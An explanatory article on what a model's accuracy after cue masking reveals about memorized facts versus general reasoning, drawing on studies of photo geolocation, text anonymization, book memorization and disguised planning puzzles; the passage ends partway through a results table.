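# What a model's remaining accuracy after cue masking says about memorized knowledge and general reasoning

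## What a masking result is asked to show

Cue masking tests how an AI model reaches a conclusion from a photograph or a piece of writing. Researchers hide the parts of the input that seem to give the answer away, give the altered input to the same model, and count how often it still answers correctly. The most straightforward use of this count is to judge whether a practical measure, such as blurring a shop sign, would have protected anyone. A more disputed use is to infer whether the model succeeds because it holds particular facts, which engineers might delete, or because it reasons in a general way, which they could not delete without harming much else.

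Suppose a tourist posts a photograph of a street without saying where she took it. The picture shows a bakery with a Dutch word on its sign, parked cars with yellow number plates front and back, and a line of roadside posts. A stranger gives the picture to a model that accepts both images and text, and the model answers that the country is the Netherlands.

That answer is an *unwanted inference*, a conclusion that a model can draw from its input but that its developers, or the people concerned, do not want it to draw. Such inferences range from mild, such as a country, to serious, such as a home address. Models can also draw them from text. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study, distinguishes the inference of undisclosed attributes from data extraction, in which an attacker gets a model to reproduce passages of its training data. In attribute inference, the model uses indirect clues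 to work out a sensitive detail that the text never states, such as an age, a location or an occupation.

The sign, the plates and the posts are *cues*, parts of the input that carry information about the answer. Blurring the sign and the plates without changing the model is *cue masking*. If the model then gets 50 of 100 photographs masked this way right, its *residual accuracy* is 50%.

To get from cues to a country, the model needs *domain facts*, which are stored pieces of knowledge that link a cue to an answer. For example, the Netherlands and Luxembourg both issue plates that are yellow at the front and back, and people write shop signs in Dutch in the Netherlands and northern Belgium. *General reasoning* is the ability to combine, compare and eliminate evidence, here by noticing that only the Netherlands fits both facts. The same process of elimination would help to find a fault in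 an engine. *Targeted unlearning* means changing a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so that it loses chosen facts but keeps its other abilities. In this example, it would remove the fact about yellow plates without making the model worse at elimination or at reading Dutch.

### Retention and the floor

Residual accuracy means little without the accuracy before the mask. *Retention* is the ratio of the two:

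R = A_masked / A_original

With 80% before the mask and 50% after it, R = 50/80, or 0.63. Some of those correct answers would have come without any evidence from the photograph. If one photograph in ten in the test set comes from the Netherlands, and no country is commoner, a program that always answers "the Netherlands" scores 10%. This is the *floor*, the accuracy reachable by chance or by naming the commonest answer. Floor-adjusted retention subtracts it from both terms:

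R_adj = (A_masked − floor) / (A_original − floor)

Here that gives (50 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 40/70, or 0.57.

The subtraction follows from a simple account of guessing. Suppose the model has enough evidence to get a share k of the photographs right, and guesses on the rest with success rate f, the floor. Its accuracy is then A = k + (1 − k)f, so k = (A − f)/(1 − f). In the example, k falls from 78% to 44%. Dividing the masked k by the original k cancels the term 1 − f and gives the adjusted formula. The correction is small in this case but large near the floor. If accuracy had dropped to 15%, plain retention would be 0.19 and adjusted retention 0.07. The adjustment assumes that the floor is the same before and after masking.

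Neither ratio shows which photographs the model still gets right. If it gets 80 out of 100 right before masking and 50 after, anywhere from 30 to 50 of the original 80 may still be right. At the lower end, the model has lost 50 correct answers and gained 20 on photographs it used to get wrong, which is hardly retention in the ordinary sense. It therefore helps to count changed answers alongside the drop in accuracy, as *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) does.

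Retention, the fraction of a model's accuracy that remains after masking, can be high because the mask hid something uninformative, not because the model reasons well. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared city-level accuracy with and without visible text such as signs and number plates. On street scenes from around the world, OpenAI's o3 fell from 46.6% to 24.0% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.8% to 21.0%, a retention of 0.52 and 0.43. On places of interest in the United States, the same models had a retention of 0.72 and 0.77, but their accuracy with the text visible was already below 28%. Li and colleagues point out that the text in those pictures is often a chain's name, which does little to identify the city.

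### The argument from residual accuracy

The disputed argument goes from a number of this kind to a claim about what unlearning can achieve. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. The experimenters hid the known cues.
2. The model still succeeds in many cases.
3. So the model does not depend on facts about those cues.
4. So it uses general reasoning.
5. So unlearning facts cannot remove the inference without wider damage.

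Listing the cues left in the picture after masking matters for step 1, because the "known" cues are only the ones somebody thought of. When an experimenter blurs the sign and the plates in the Dutch street, the posts remain visible. *GeoCloak* (2026) describes a photograph from Columbus, Ohio, in which removing a Tiffany & Co. façade left the prediction unchanged because the model used other cues. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) reports similar behavior in o3 when a picture contains several clues.

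The floor and any check on whether a model could exploit the test's composition both matter for step 2, because they affect how much success there is to explain.

Step 3 contains an easily missed error. Success on the masked photograph shows only that the model could answer without the plates. When the plates were visible, the model may have relied on them entirely, and used the posts only after the plates were masked. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many models write before an answer, is evidence of which cue the model used, provided that the trace names what actually determined the answer.

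Step 4 holds only if nothing else explains the model's success. The model may have seen this street in training and remembered it. It may have reconstructed the blurred word from the shape of the sign. Or it may know a fact about Dutch roadside posts, in which case it has used one stored fact in place of another. Photographs that cannot have been in the training data help rule out the first explanation, and Li and colleagues collected 220 private ones for this purpose. They don't rule out the third, since a fact about posts applies to new photographs as well as old ones.

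The direct evidence for step 5 is an experiment that deletes the facts from the model, then measures both the unwanted inference and everything else the model should still do. Step 5 would need this evidence even if step 4 were true, because general reasoning needs something to reason from.

### Recall and reasoning in one answer

Naming a country from a number plate takes both memorized facts and reasoning, but the move from step 3 to step 4 treats evidence against one as evidence for the other. The model must know that certain countries issue yellow plates, and it must apply that fact to the car in the image. If it lacks either the fact or the ability to apply it, the plate's colour doesn't help it rule out any countries. *From Pixels to Places* gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, placing a street in Jakarta, noted a plate that began with the letter B and stated that B is the registration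 code for the Jakarta area. It combined this with the language of the road signs and an apartment block in the background.

In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memory from reasoning by training models to label each step of their written output. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a question with its correct answer and had it write a plan for getting from the question to the answer. GPT-4o labeled each step "memory" if it needed factual knowledge and "reason" if it needed reasoning. Its instructions defined factual knowledge as information that agrees with objective reality and that evidence or observation can verify, such as scientific facts and historical events, but included no comparable definition of reasoning. For each memory step, GPT-4o also wrote a question, and a second instance of GPT-4o supplied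 the answer, which went into the plan. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller open models on the finished plans, with special trainable markers before each step.

Their worked example asks whether mixed martial arts come entirely from the games of the Roman Colosseum. Three memory steps describe the modern sport, the Roman games and the modern sport's rules. One reason step compares the sport with the games, and another concludes that the answer is no. A similar plan for the Dutch street would have one memory step for the plates, one for the language, and a reason step that finds the one country on both lists.

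The memory and reason labels do not fully separate recall from reasoning. In the martial-arts plan, the step that compares the two also mentions that Roman combat was often deadly, a checkable fact of the kind the instructions assign to memory. When a smaller OpenAI model judged the output of the fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, it classed 89 to 94% of the memory steps as factual knowledge, depending on the test set, but only 71 to 78% of the reason steps as reasoning. Shuffling the two labels during training lowered the fine-tuned model's average accuracy from 82.3% to 79.8%, so correct labels helped a little, but most of the performance did not depend on them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that chains with several dependent steps may not divide neatly into recall and reasoning.

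The method is useful to the argument from masking because it shows what goes into an answer, but it cannot establish where those ingredients are stored in the model. A memory label marks a sentence that states a fact. It does not show whether anyone could delete that fact from the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, also object that training a model to use such labels changes the process being studied.

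Wang and colleagues distinguish retrieval from reasoning by how much each transforms information. In their account, retrieval brings up information with little or no change, reasoning derives something new by inference, calculation or comparison, and most tasks fall somewhere on a continuum between the two. They also argue that one cannot tell from a single accuracy figure whether a correct answer reflects memorized knowledge or actual reasoning. This objection applies fully to residual accuracy, which is a single accuracy figure.

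Another scheme gives each step two scores instead of one label. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) checks the knowledge in a step against outside sources and separately measures how much the step reduces uncertainty about the final answer. In the street photograph example, "Yellow plates front and back mean the Netherlands or Luxembourg" would score high on both because it is correct and removes most of the uncertainty, yet it is plain recall. A model can therefore get much closer to an answer with very little reasoning.

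*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation more narrowly still, as near-exact reproduction of a sequence the model has seen before, and warns against counting every correct recall as memorisation. Such reproduction typically fails once the wording changes much. The plate fact still applies with new wording, new streets and new camera angles, but that does not make it reasoning. A test that rules out word-for-word memory does not rule out the use of domain facts.

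Interpretability research supports the view that models use memorized knowledge and general reasoning together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found one internal step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin, alongside a shortcut from the question to the answer. When they suppressed the internal representation of Texas and activated that of California, the model applied the same procedure to the new state and answered Sacramento. If that pattern is common, an inference can rely on general reasoning and still fail when the model loses a fact. However, this evidence comes from a single prompt, and the intervention was temporary rather than a lasting change to the weights. Lindsey and colleagues also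 say that their tracing gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Reasoning can also improve recall itself. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models with reasoning switched on and off, using mostly simple factual questions that need no chain of deductions. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they hardly ever reached without it. Part of the gain did not require meaningful text. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Much of the rest came from the model recalling related facts on the way to the answer. If a model does better on masked photographs with reasoning on, the improvement may therefore come from more reliable recall.

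*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured the gain from reasoning across 13 subject areas. The gain was largest in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and negative in areas that depend on knowledge, where reasoning added noise and could not make up for missing facts. This is compatible with *Thinking to Recall*, since reasoning may help a model recall a fact stored in its weights but cannot supply one that is missing. If photographs behave like exam questions, which would need to be tested, deleting enough domain facts would make the unwanted inference less accurate however well the model reasons.

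Some evidence points to a clearer division between recall and reasoning. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), disabling the internal circuits associated with recall cut factual accuracy sharply and left reasoning unaffected, while disabling the reasoning circuits did the opposite. The test had 60 questions, half recall tasks and half linguistic puzzles chosen to need little outside knowledge. Separating recall from reasoning across two kinds of task is weaker evidence than separating them within one task that uses both, such as naming a country from a photograph.

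### A changed photograph and a changed model

The argument's most basic problem is that masking changes the input, while unlearning changes the model. Write M for the model, x for the original photograph, x′ for the masked one, and M′ for the model after unlearning. A masking experiment compares M(x) with M(x′). Step 5 is a claim about M′(x), which the experiment never observes. The weights don't change during the masking test, so the model can still apply any fact it has stored about plates, signs and posts to the remaining cues.

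Masking and unlearning also remove different things. Blurring the plates hides their colour, their letter pattern and, if the picture is sharp enough to read it, the country code NL on the blue strip, so the model can't use anything it knows about them. Deleting the fact about yellow plates leaves the plates visible, and the model may still read the code. A mask therefore removes more from a single photograph, but a successful deletion affects every photograph in which the colour of a plate would have mattered.

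Accuracy after masking therefore does not predict the result of unlearning. Retention of 0.57 is not an estimate of how much of the inference would survive unlearning. Accuracy at the floor after masking would not guarantee that unlearning would work either, because the facts might resist deletion, or might be removable only together with knowledge that people want the model to keep. A masking result can still help show which facts would be too narrow a target. If the model still names the Netherlands with the sign and the plates hidden, deleting only the facts about Dutch signs and yellow plates will probably leave the model able to make the inference from whatever else it used. In the invented street, the obvious candidate is the posts.

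## The cues that remain after a mask

Hiding cues one at a time can make each one look unimportant. Suppose researchers test a model on 100 street photographs, each with a shop sign and a number plate. With everything visible, the model names the right country for 80. It gets 78 right with the signs blurred (retention 0.98) and 79 with the plates blurred (0.99), but only 25 with both blurred (0.31). Researchers who tried only the single masks would conclude that the model hardly uses signs or plates.

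These numbers are invented. If a mask never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model needs the sign in 2 of the 80 photographs, the plate in 1, neither in 25, and at least one of the two in the other 52. In those 52 the cues are *redundant*, because either is enough on its own and blurring only one leaves the answer correct. Once the signs are gone, 53 of the 78 correct answers depend on the plates, and so on a stored fact about which countries use them. The residual accuracy of 78% therefore doesn't show that the model can do without such facts.

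Cues can also be informative only in combination. In the Dutch street, the sign and the plates each narrow the location to two countries, and together they identify the Netherlands. A model that needs both will fail when either is masked, so each cue will look very important when masked alone. The drop in accuracy from a single mask therefore depends on how the cues overlap as well as on how much the model uses the masked cue. Testing every combination of masks would separate these two effects, but the number of combinations doubles with each added cue, from 4 for two cues to 1,024 for ten.

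Redundant cues are just as common in writing. *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a commenter who mentions being 9 when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. If a tool hides only one of these statements, the usual scoring counts it as half a success because it found about half of the revealing words, but the age is still easy to infer. If the tool hides "25", the model needs the first iPhone's release year, 2007, the date of the comment and a little arithmetic.

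### Single masks on Los Angeles streets

A masking experiment has to find the cue, remove it, fill the gap, and separate the effect of losing the cue from the effect of damaging the picture. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* does all four. It uses 9,085 street-view images from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles, including Hollywood, Koreatown and Long Beach. It tests CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption and can therefore choose the region whose caption fits best.

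Without further training, CLIP chose the right region for 39.03% of the test images. Training a new output stage while leaving the image encoder, the part of CLIP that processes the picture, unchanged left accuracy about the same, at 38.52% or 41.45% depending on the method. Three methods that also adapted the encoder reached between 75.94% and 82.10%. Full fine-tuning, the most thorough of the three, cut the average distance between a photograph and the centre of the predicted region from 12.3 to 3.9 km. Most of the ability therefore appeared only after the encoder was trained on 6,359 labelled pictures of these eight places.

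The researchers used automatic detectors to find four kinds of cue: text, vehicles, vegetation and sky. An inpainting algorithm filled each masked area from the surrounding pixels. For every cue mask, they also made a random mask with the same number of pixels, because hiding a third of a photograph may lower a model's accuracy regardless of what was hidden. If removing the trees lowered accuracy by 10 points and a random mask of equal area lowered it by 9, only about 1 point would be due to the trees themselves. The control is imperfect, since a random mask can happen to cover a street sign, but without it large cues would tend to look more important than small ones because of their size.

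They measured the effect of each mask in two ways:

accuracy drop = Acc(original) − Acc(cue removed)

switch rate = share of images for which the predicted region changes

The accuracy drop is the share of correct answers lost after masking minus the share gained. The switch rate counts both, along with changes from one wrong answer to another, so it measures how unstable the predictions are and is always at least as large as the accuracy drop.

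For the version adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, removing vegetation changed 7.92% of predictions, removing sky 5.65%, removing vehicles 1.91%, and removing text 1.83%. On a test set of 1,363 images, that is about 108 changed answers for vegetation and 25 for text. This version had 78.36% accuracy on the original images, so its accuracy without vegetation must have been at least 70.4%, a retention of at least 0.90.

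That figure bears on step 4 of the argument, which infers general reasoning from residual accuracy. CLIP processes the picture in one pass and returns a region without writing a reasoning trace, which leaves little room for the comparison and elimination meant in step 4. If CLIP can keep nine tenths of its accuracy after losing the most influential of the four cues, high retention in a model that does reason is weak evidence that reasoning produced it.

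Text may have been useful despite its low switch rate. The researchers removed only one kind of cue at a time, so other cues could have replaced it, as in the invented example. They left roads and buildings in every masked picture because filling the large gaps left by removing them might have changed the geometry of the scene. They warn against ranking the cues by importance, since the masks differed in area and the detectors differed in quality.

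Two further tests altered the whole image. One reduced each image to its edges, removing colour and fine texture but leaving the outlines of text, windows, vehicles and trees. The original CLIP got 21.5% of these images right and the fully fine-tuned model got 38.3%, but the fine-tuned model kept a smaller fraction of its accuracy on unaltered images, with a plain retention of 0.47 against CLIP's 0.55. The study concludes that adaptation brings more correct answers on degraded images without preserving a larger fraction of the original accuracy.

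That conclusion does not hold after a correction for guessing. With eight regions, the most common one must make up at least 12.5% of the test images, so always guessing it would give a floor of at least 12.5% accuracy. Subtracting 12.5 from each accuracy gives a retention of (21.5 − 12.5)/(39.0 − 12.5) = 0.34 for the original model and (38.3 − 12.5)/(82.1 − 12.5) = 0.37 for the fine-tuned one. This reverses their order, and a higher floor would widen the gap. Plain retention favors a weak model because a larger part of its accuracy could have come from guessing, which still works after masking.

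In the other test, the researchers cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled them. The adapted models changed 43 to 46% of their answers, compared with 11 to 15% for the versions with an unchanged encoder. The arrangement of a street seems to be a separate cue that survives the removal of any single object. But shuffling also damages recognition in general. It cut the original CLIP's accuracy on a standard set of object pictures from 89.65% to 33.90%.

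Memory of particular places could account for some of the adapted models' success. The researchers took four views in different directions at each coordinate and split the images randomly between training and testing. As a result, 55% of the test images share a coordinate with a training image, and 80% lie within 50 metres of one. For example, a model may have learned one corner of Koreatown from the north and then recognized it from the east.

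### Hiding all the visible text

Masking a whole class of cues leaves less redundancy, because the model can no longer use one sign in place of another. The street scenes with and without visible text discussed earlier come from IMAGEO-Bench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues. They write that city-level accuracy on these scenes fell by 22 to 28%, but their table shows that these are percentage points. Relative to the original accuracy, the loss was about twice as large.

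Without text, the models often got the city wrong but the region right, which the city score doesn't show. The median error rose from 3.7 to 186.9 km for o3 and from 2.6 to 110.6 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so half of Gemini's answers without text were still within about 111 km of the correct location.

It is less certain how much of the loss is due to the text itself. Li and colleagues call the test a masking experiment, but they also describe it as a comparison of images with and without textual cues, which could mean two different groups of pictures. The scores don't rule this out. o3 scored 42.0% on the full set of street scenes and 46.6% with text visible, so the 46.6% probably comes from a subset. If the groups did differ, some of the gap would reflect other differences between them. For example, pictures with signs are more often urban, and nearly all the models did better on urban scenes.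 Li and colleagues also don't report results for random masks of equal area.

Their sample answers suggest which cues replace text. In a picture from Echternach, Luxembourg, with no readable words, o3 pointed to a green metal handrail, ivy on the tree trunks and a pastel stucco house. It described them as characteristic of river valleys in western Germany and answered Cochem, about 70 km away. If o3 really used those cues, it associated building styles with regions, and it was wrong because the same styles occur across the border.

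### Writing with the names removed

Text anonymization is cue masking applied to writing, and researchers were measuring what survives it before most of the work on photographs. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled eight attributes of their owners, such as age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the human labels 85.5% of the time. Because people inferred the labels from the profiles, the figure measures agreement with careful human readers, who could also see which forum each comment came from.

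A commercial anonymizer from Microsoft then replaced the locations, people, organizations, events, dates, ages and numbers that it detected in the comments with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, a retention of 0.64. Regional slang and turns of phrase remained. In the paper's best-known example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. The phrase names no place, so a tool that looks for names would not flag it.

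Staab and colleagues also had the human labellers rate from 1 to 5 how hard each attribute was to infer. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy at each level for the attributes that the anonymizer covers.

| Hardness for people | Original text | Anonymized text | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 0.62 |
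| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 0.89 |

Staab and colleagues describe level 4 as often needing a search for extra information, such as where a local drink comes from, but less reasoning than level 3. The items that depend on looking something up lost far more accuracy than those that depend on reasoning. This seems at first to support the view that residual accuracy reflects reasoning, since we would expect this pattern if reasoning held up better under masking than memorized facts did.

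The tool's choice of what to mask explains the pattern at least as well. It removes names, which are what people look up, so Level 4 may have lost more accuracy because the tool masked its cues more often, regardless of how the model used them. The ratings also reflect what the labellers knew, not what the model knew. A labeller who had to look up a drink lacked a fact that GPT-4 may have stored, and an inference that felt like pure reasoning to a labeller used facts the labeller already had. Level 5 is weak evidence for either explanation, since its percentages match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 13 and the small loss may be a single answer.

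### Masks that follow the model's next choice

A fixed mask removes only the cues its designer thought of. A stricter test removes a cue, checks which one the model uses next, and removes that too. Staab and colleagues (2024) automated this for text. One model tries to infer attributes of a text's author and explains its inference, a second model rewrites the passages that supported it, and the first model tries again on the rewritten text. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the author's sex. The first model then based its guess on subtler features of the wording, and after the second round it could no longer infer the author's sex with any certainty. Across the whole test, inference accuracy fell from 66.3% to 45.3% after three rounds.

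The procedure finds substitute cues that a single pass would miss. The first model can make a new guess from new evidence, which shows that the cues are redundant. A good deal of accuracy remained after masking, even though the second model could rewrite whole passages. The procedure also depends on the first model explaining its guesses accurately, because the second model may never remove a cue that the first model uses but doesn't mention.

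Two studies from 2026 applied model-guided editing to photographs. In *GeoCloak*'s Columbus example, the model kept its answer after its main cue was removed, a pattern the paper calls "compensatory cue reweighting". The evidence for this mechanism is a set of such examples, but the study also measured how much accuracy remains. The researchers had o3 list the cues in 172 photographs, covered the top-ranked cue in each with a white patch, and asked o3 for the location again. City accuracy fell only from 28.64% to 25.41%, or by about six photographs.

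Retention under this mask may have been high, at 0.89, partly because the ranking often led the researchers to mask a minor cue. The score for each cue gives a weight of 0.8 to how little of the picture the cue covers and 0.2 to how informative it is about the location, so a small, moderately informative sign can outrank a large, highly distinctive façade.

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) removed several cues from each of 525 outdoor photographs taken around the world. They excluded famous landmarks and anything that gave the location directly. In their test, a model with access to web search lists the visible cues, then narrows the location from country to street. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 48.38% of the original photographs within 25 km of the true location and 16.95% within 1 km. After the researchers removed the revealing cues and filled the gaps, those figures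 fell to 44.00% and 10.86%.

Both studies report accuracy at several scales, and in both the mask did the most damage at the finest one. Retention is in brackets.

| Scale | One cue covered, o3 (*GeoCloak*) | Revealing clues removed, GPT-5-mini (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Country, or within 750 km | 97.70% → 95.52% (0.98) | 78.67% → 75.43% (0.96) |
| State, or within 200 km | 72.41% → 66.96% (0.92) | 66.86% → 63.05% (0.94) |
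| City, or within 25 km | 28.64% → 25.41% (0.89) | 48.38% → 44.00% (0.91) |
| Street, or within 1 km | 13.37% → 9.82% (0.73) | 16.95% → 10.86% (0.64) |

Country-level accuracy in the first column is not very informative, because those photographs come from a collection that Shi and colleagues describe as limited to California. A model that always answered "the United States" would score close to 100%. The second column does not have this problem, and its retention also falls steadily from the country level to the street level.

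An analysis of reasoning traces supports the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues counted the clues in the traces of Google's Gemini 3 Flash for photographs it had located correctly. For photographs placed within 1 km, 69.2% of the traces mentioned signs and 65.7% mentioned small items of infrastructure. For those located only roughly, the most common clues were the type of environment (79.7%), plants (75.4%) and climate (75.4%). The researchers conclude that broad features of a scene support a rough location and small, distinctive details support a precise one. The counts exclude photographs the model got wrong, where signs may have been just as common, so the removal experiment is better evidence.

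This difference in scale accounts for much of the accuracy that remains after a mask. Researchers can blur a sign or a license plate, but they can't remove all evidence of the climate from a photograph. Accuracy at naming the country will therefore stay high under almost any mask that leaves the scene recognizable, but accuracy at naming the street will not. A report of high retained accuracy is hard to interpret unless it states how precisely the model had to name the location.

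Both teams found that adding false cues lowers accuracy much more than removing real ones. The full method of Shi and colleagues picks a place with similar scenery and changes a few details in the photograph to match it. This cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy within 25 km to 9.14%, compared with 44.00% when cues were only removed. In one photograph from San Diego, the editor changed the name on a ship to *Endeavour*, "Berkeley" to "Sydney" and an American flag to an Australian one, and the model answered Sydney. Because such edits give the model new evidence for a wrong answer, its accuracy afterward isn't residual accuracy in the sense used here. These errors do show that the model uses domain facts, since an Australian flag can mislead only a model that has learned which country it belongs to.

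The clearest sign of general reasoning in any of these experiments comes from the photographs that a model still located precisely after the edits. Shi and colleagues found that in 65% of them, the model had identified the altered details as inconsistent with the rest of the scene and discarded them. Checking evidence for consistency is a skill that applies far beyond geography. These cases are few, however. Gemini 3 Flash placed only 20 of the edited photographs (3.81%) within 1 km. A model must also have learned what Australian streets look like to recognize that an Australian flag doesn't fit a street.

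### What the substitutes depend on

Substitute cues could explain all of the residual accuracy in these studies, because none of the masks removed all the evidence. The Los Angeles images kept their roads and buildings, the anonymized comments kept their phrasing, and the photographs in the 2026 studies kept their vegetation and light. It is unknown whether substitutes do explain all of it. To find out, researchers would have to keep removing cues until accuracy reached the floor, or until nothing informative was left and the model still succeeded. The second outcome would suggest that the model used something other than visible cues, such as a memory of the picture.

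Each substitute needs a stored link to the answer for a reason that a little probability makes plain. Suppose a model has narrowed a street down to two countries, A and B, and still has two cues, c₁ and c₂. If the cues occur independently within each country, the odds between the countries are:

P(A | c₁, c₂) / P(B | c₁, c₂) = P(A)/P(B) × P(c₁ | A)/P(c₁ | B) × P(c₂ | A)/P(c₂ | B)

If a type of roadside post stands on 60% of streets in country A and 6% of streets in country B, seeing one multiplies the odds of A over B by ten. That ratio is a fact about the domain, while multiplying it by the ratios for other cues is general reasoning. A model that has learned nothing about the posts has to treat them as equally likely in both countries, so the ratio is 1 and seeing a post doesn't change the odds, however good the model is at combining evidence. This is true even if the model doesn't carry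 out the calculation explicitly.

A model can also get the link from a web search rather than from its weights. Shi and colleagues let their models search the web, and in a simpler version of their test, this raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy within 1 km from 7.62% to 11.05%. Accuracy within 25 km did not improve; it was 39.24% without search and 37.52% with it. The model's stored knowledge seems to have been enough for the rougher location.

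Some cues, such as a comment that gives the author's age or a road sign that names the town, require only reading. Masks usually remove these direct statements first, and the anonymizer had its largest effect at hardness level 1, where they are most common. The answers that are still correct after such a mask therefore depend more on stored facts than the original answers did, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument from residual accuracy assumes.

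Some of the facts behind the surviving cues are more broadly useful than others, which leaves the argument some force. Knowing that drivers make hook turns in Melbourne has few other uses. Knowing which plants grow in which climate also helps with biology, farming and travel advice, and knowing that the height of the sun depends on latitude is basic astronomy. The cues that are hardest to mask, such as vegetation, climate and light, draw mostly on this broader knowledge. Deleting it would impair the model on more tasks, even though it consists of facts.

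## Telling recognition from memory apart from reasoning

A correct answer after masking can be evidence of memory or of reasoning, depending on what the mask hid. Suppose someone blacks out a character's name in a paragraph from a novel, and nothing else there reveals it. A model that supplies the right name almost certainly encountered the book in training. Suppose instead that someone replaces every familiar word in a logic puzzle with an invented one but leaves the rules intact. Remembering the original wording would then help little, so a model that solves the puzzle has probably worked it out.

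The mask on the novel hides the evidence for the answer but leaves the book recognizable, unlike the mask on the puzzle, which hides only the puzzle's identity. Blurring the shop signs in a photograph of a famous square is more like masking the novel, because the square stays recognizable. High residual accuracy on such photographs would point toward memory, whereas under step 4 of the argument it would count as a sign of general reasoning.

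### A missing name in a novel

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, used a test called the *name cloze* to find out which books OpenAI's models had memorized. From each of 571 works of fiction, they took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) that contained one character's name and no other names. They replaced the name with a blank and told the model to guess the missing name. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would be right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers also tried the test, using only the passages, and got none right. One person's score is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the test's design, because the passages contain almost nothing from which to infer the name.

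Such a low floor makes each correct answer informative. Suppose a model that remembers a passage fills in the name 90% of the time. A model that doesn't remember it succeeds about 0.6% of the time, so a correct answer is 150 times as likely from a model that remembers the passage. For a question with a 10% floor, such as which country a photograph shows, the ratio would be only 9.

In 2023, GPT-4 correctly filled in 98% of the names from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first Harry Potter book and 62% from *Pride and Prejudice*. It averaged 24.4% for novels from before 1923 and 23.5% for science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% for bestsellers and 2.0% for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. For books from before 1928, accuracy correlated with the number of Google results for short excerpts (rank correlation 0.74). The number of copies online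 should not matter if GPT-4 were inferring the names from the passages.

BERT, an older Google model, was a rare case in which Chang and colleagues could check the method against known training data. The model got almost nothing right except on *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it scored 13%. They found the novel in a collection of books used to train BERT.

The same study also tested whether recognizing a book helps with other questions about it. Given a 250-word passage, GPT-4 dated the book to within 0.6 years on average for the 10% of books it knew best, and to within 14.5 years for the 10% it knew least. A reader could date a passage by reasoning from a mention of airplanes or an old-fashioned "thee", but a model that recognizes *Pride and Prejudice* can recall the year. Chang and colleagues then asked how much time passes within the passage, which encyclopedias don't list. The gap between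 well-known and little-known books was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they compared the top and bottom fifths. Recognition therefore seems to help most when the answer is a stored fact about the item, such as the location of a famous square.

Later studies found the same dependence on exposure. *OWL* (2025) reports high accuracy on famous titles and almost none on less prominent works. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with every name hidden, models did better on passages from their training data than on other passages, by about 10% for newer models. Accuracy rose for nearly all the models when only one name was hidden and the others stayed visible. The other names probably served as cues, which is why the original test allowed only one name per passage.

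### A puzzle with unfamiliar words

Blocksworld is a standard planning puzzle in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues disguised it as Mystery Blocksworld by keeping the rules and changing the words. In the version in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a solver may "attack" an object only if "province", "planet" and "harmony" are true, and afterwards "pain" is true of the object. In the original wording, a solver may pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, it is on the table and the hand is empty. The solution to the disguised puzzle is the same sequence of moves with different names.

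Early models did very badly on the disguised puzzles. The developers of the *PlanBench* (2022) benchmark later ran it on GPT-4, which solved 26 of 600 puzzles with misleading words and 12 of 600 with random ones. They concluded that its success on ordinary Blocksworld came more from pattern matching than from reasoning. OpenAI's o1 did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, a retention of 0.54. Because o1 might have seen the published disguise in training, the researchers also made a new one from random strings, and o1 solved 37.3% of those puzzles.

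A drop in accuracy when a puzzle's words are replaced does not prove that the model had memorized solutions. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles while replacing more and more of the words. The model solved 27 with the ordinary words and 16 with all of them replaced, though the shortest solutions were identical. The extra failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point. Meaningful words may make the rules easier to follow, as they would for a person. With only 40 puzzles, each success rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

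More recent models keep most of their accuracy after cue masking. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, and then replaced every name with a random string. A separate program checked each plan the models produced.

| Model | Solved with ordinary words | Solved with random strings | Retention |
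|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 0.94 |
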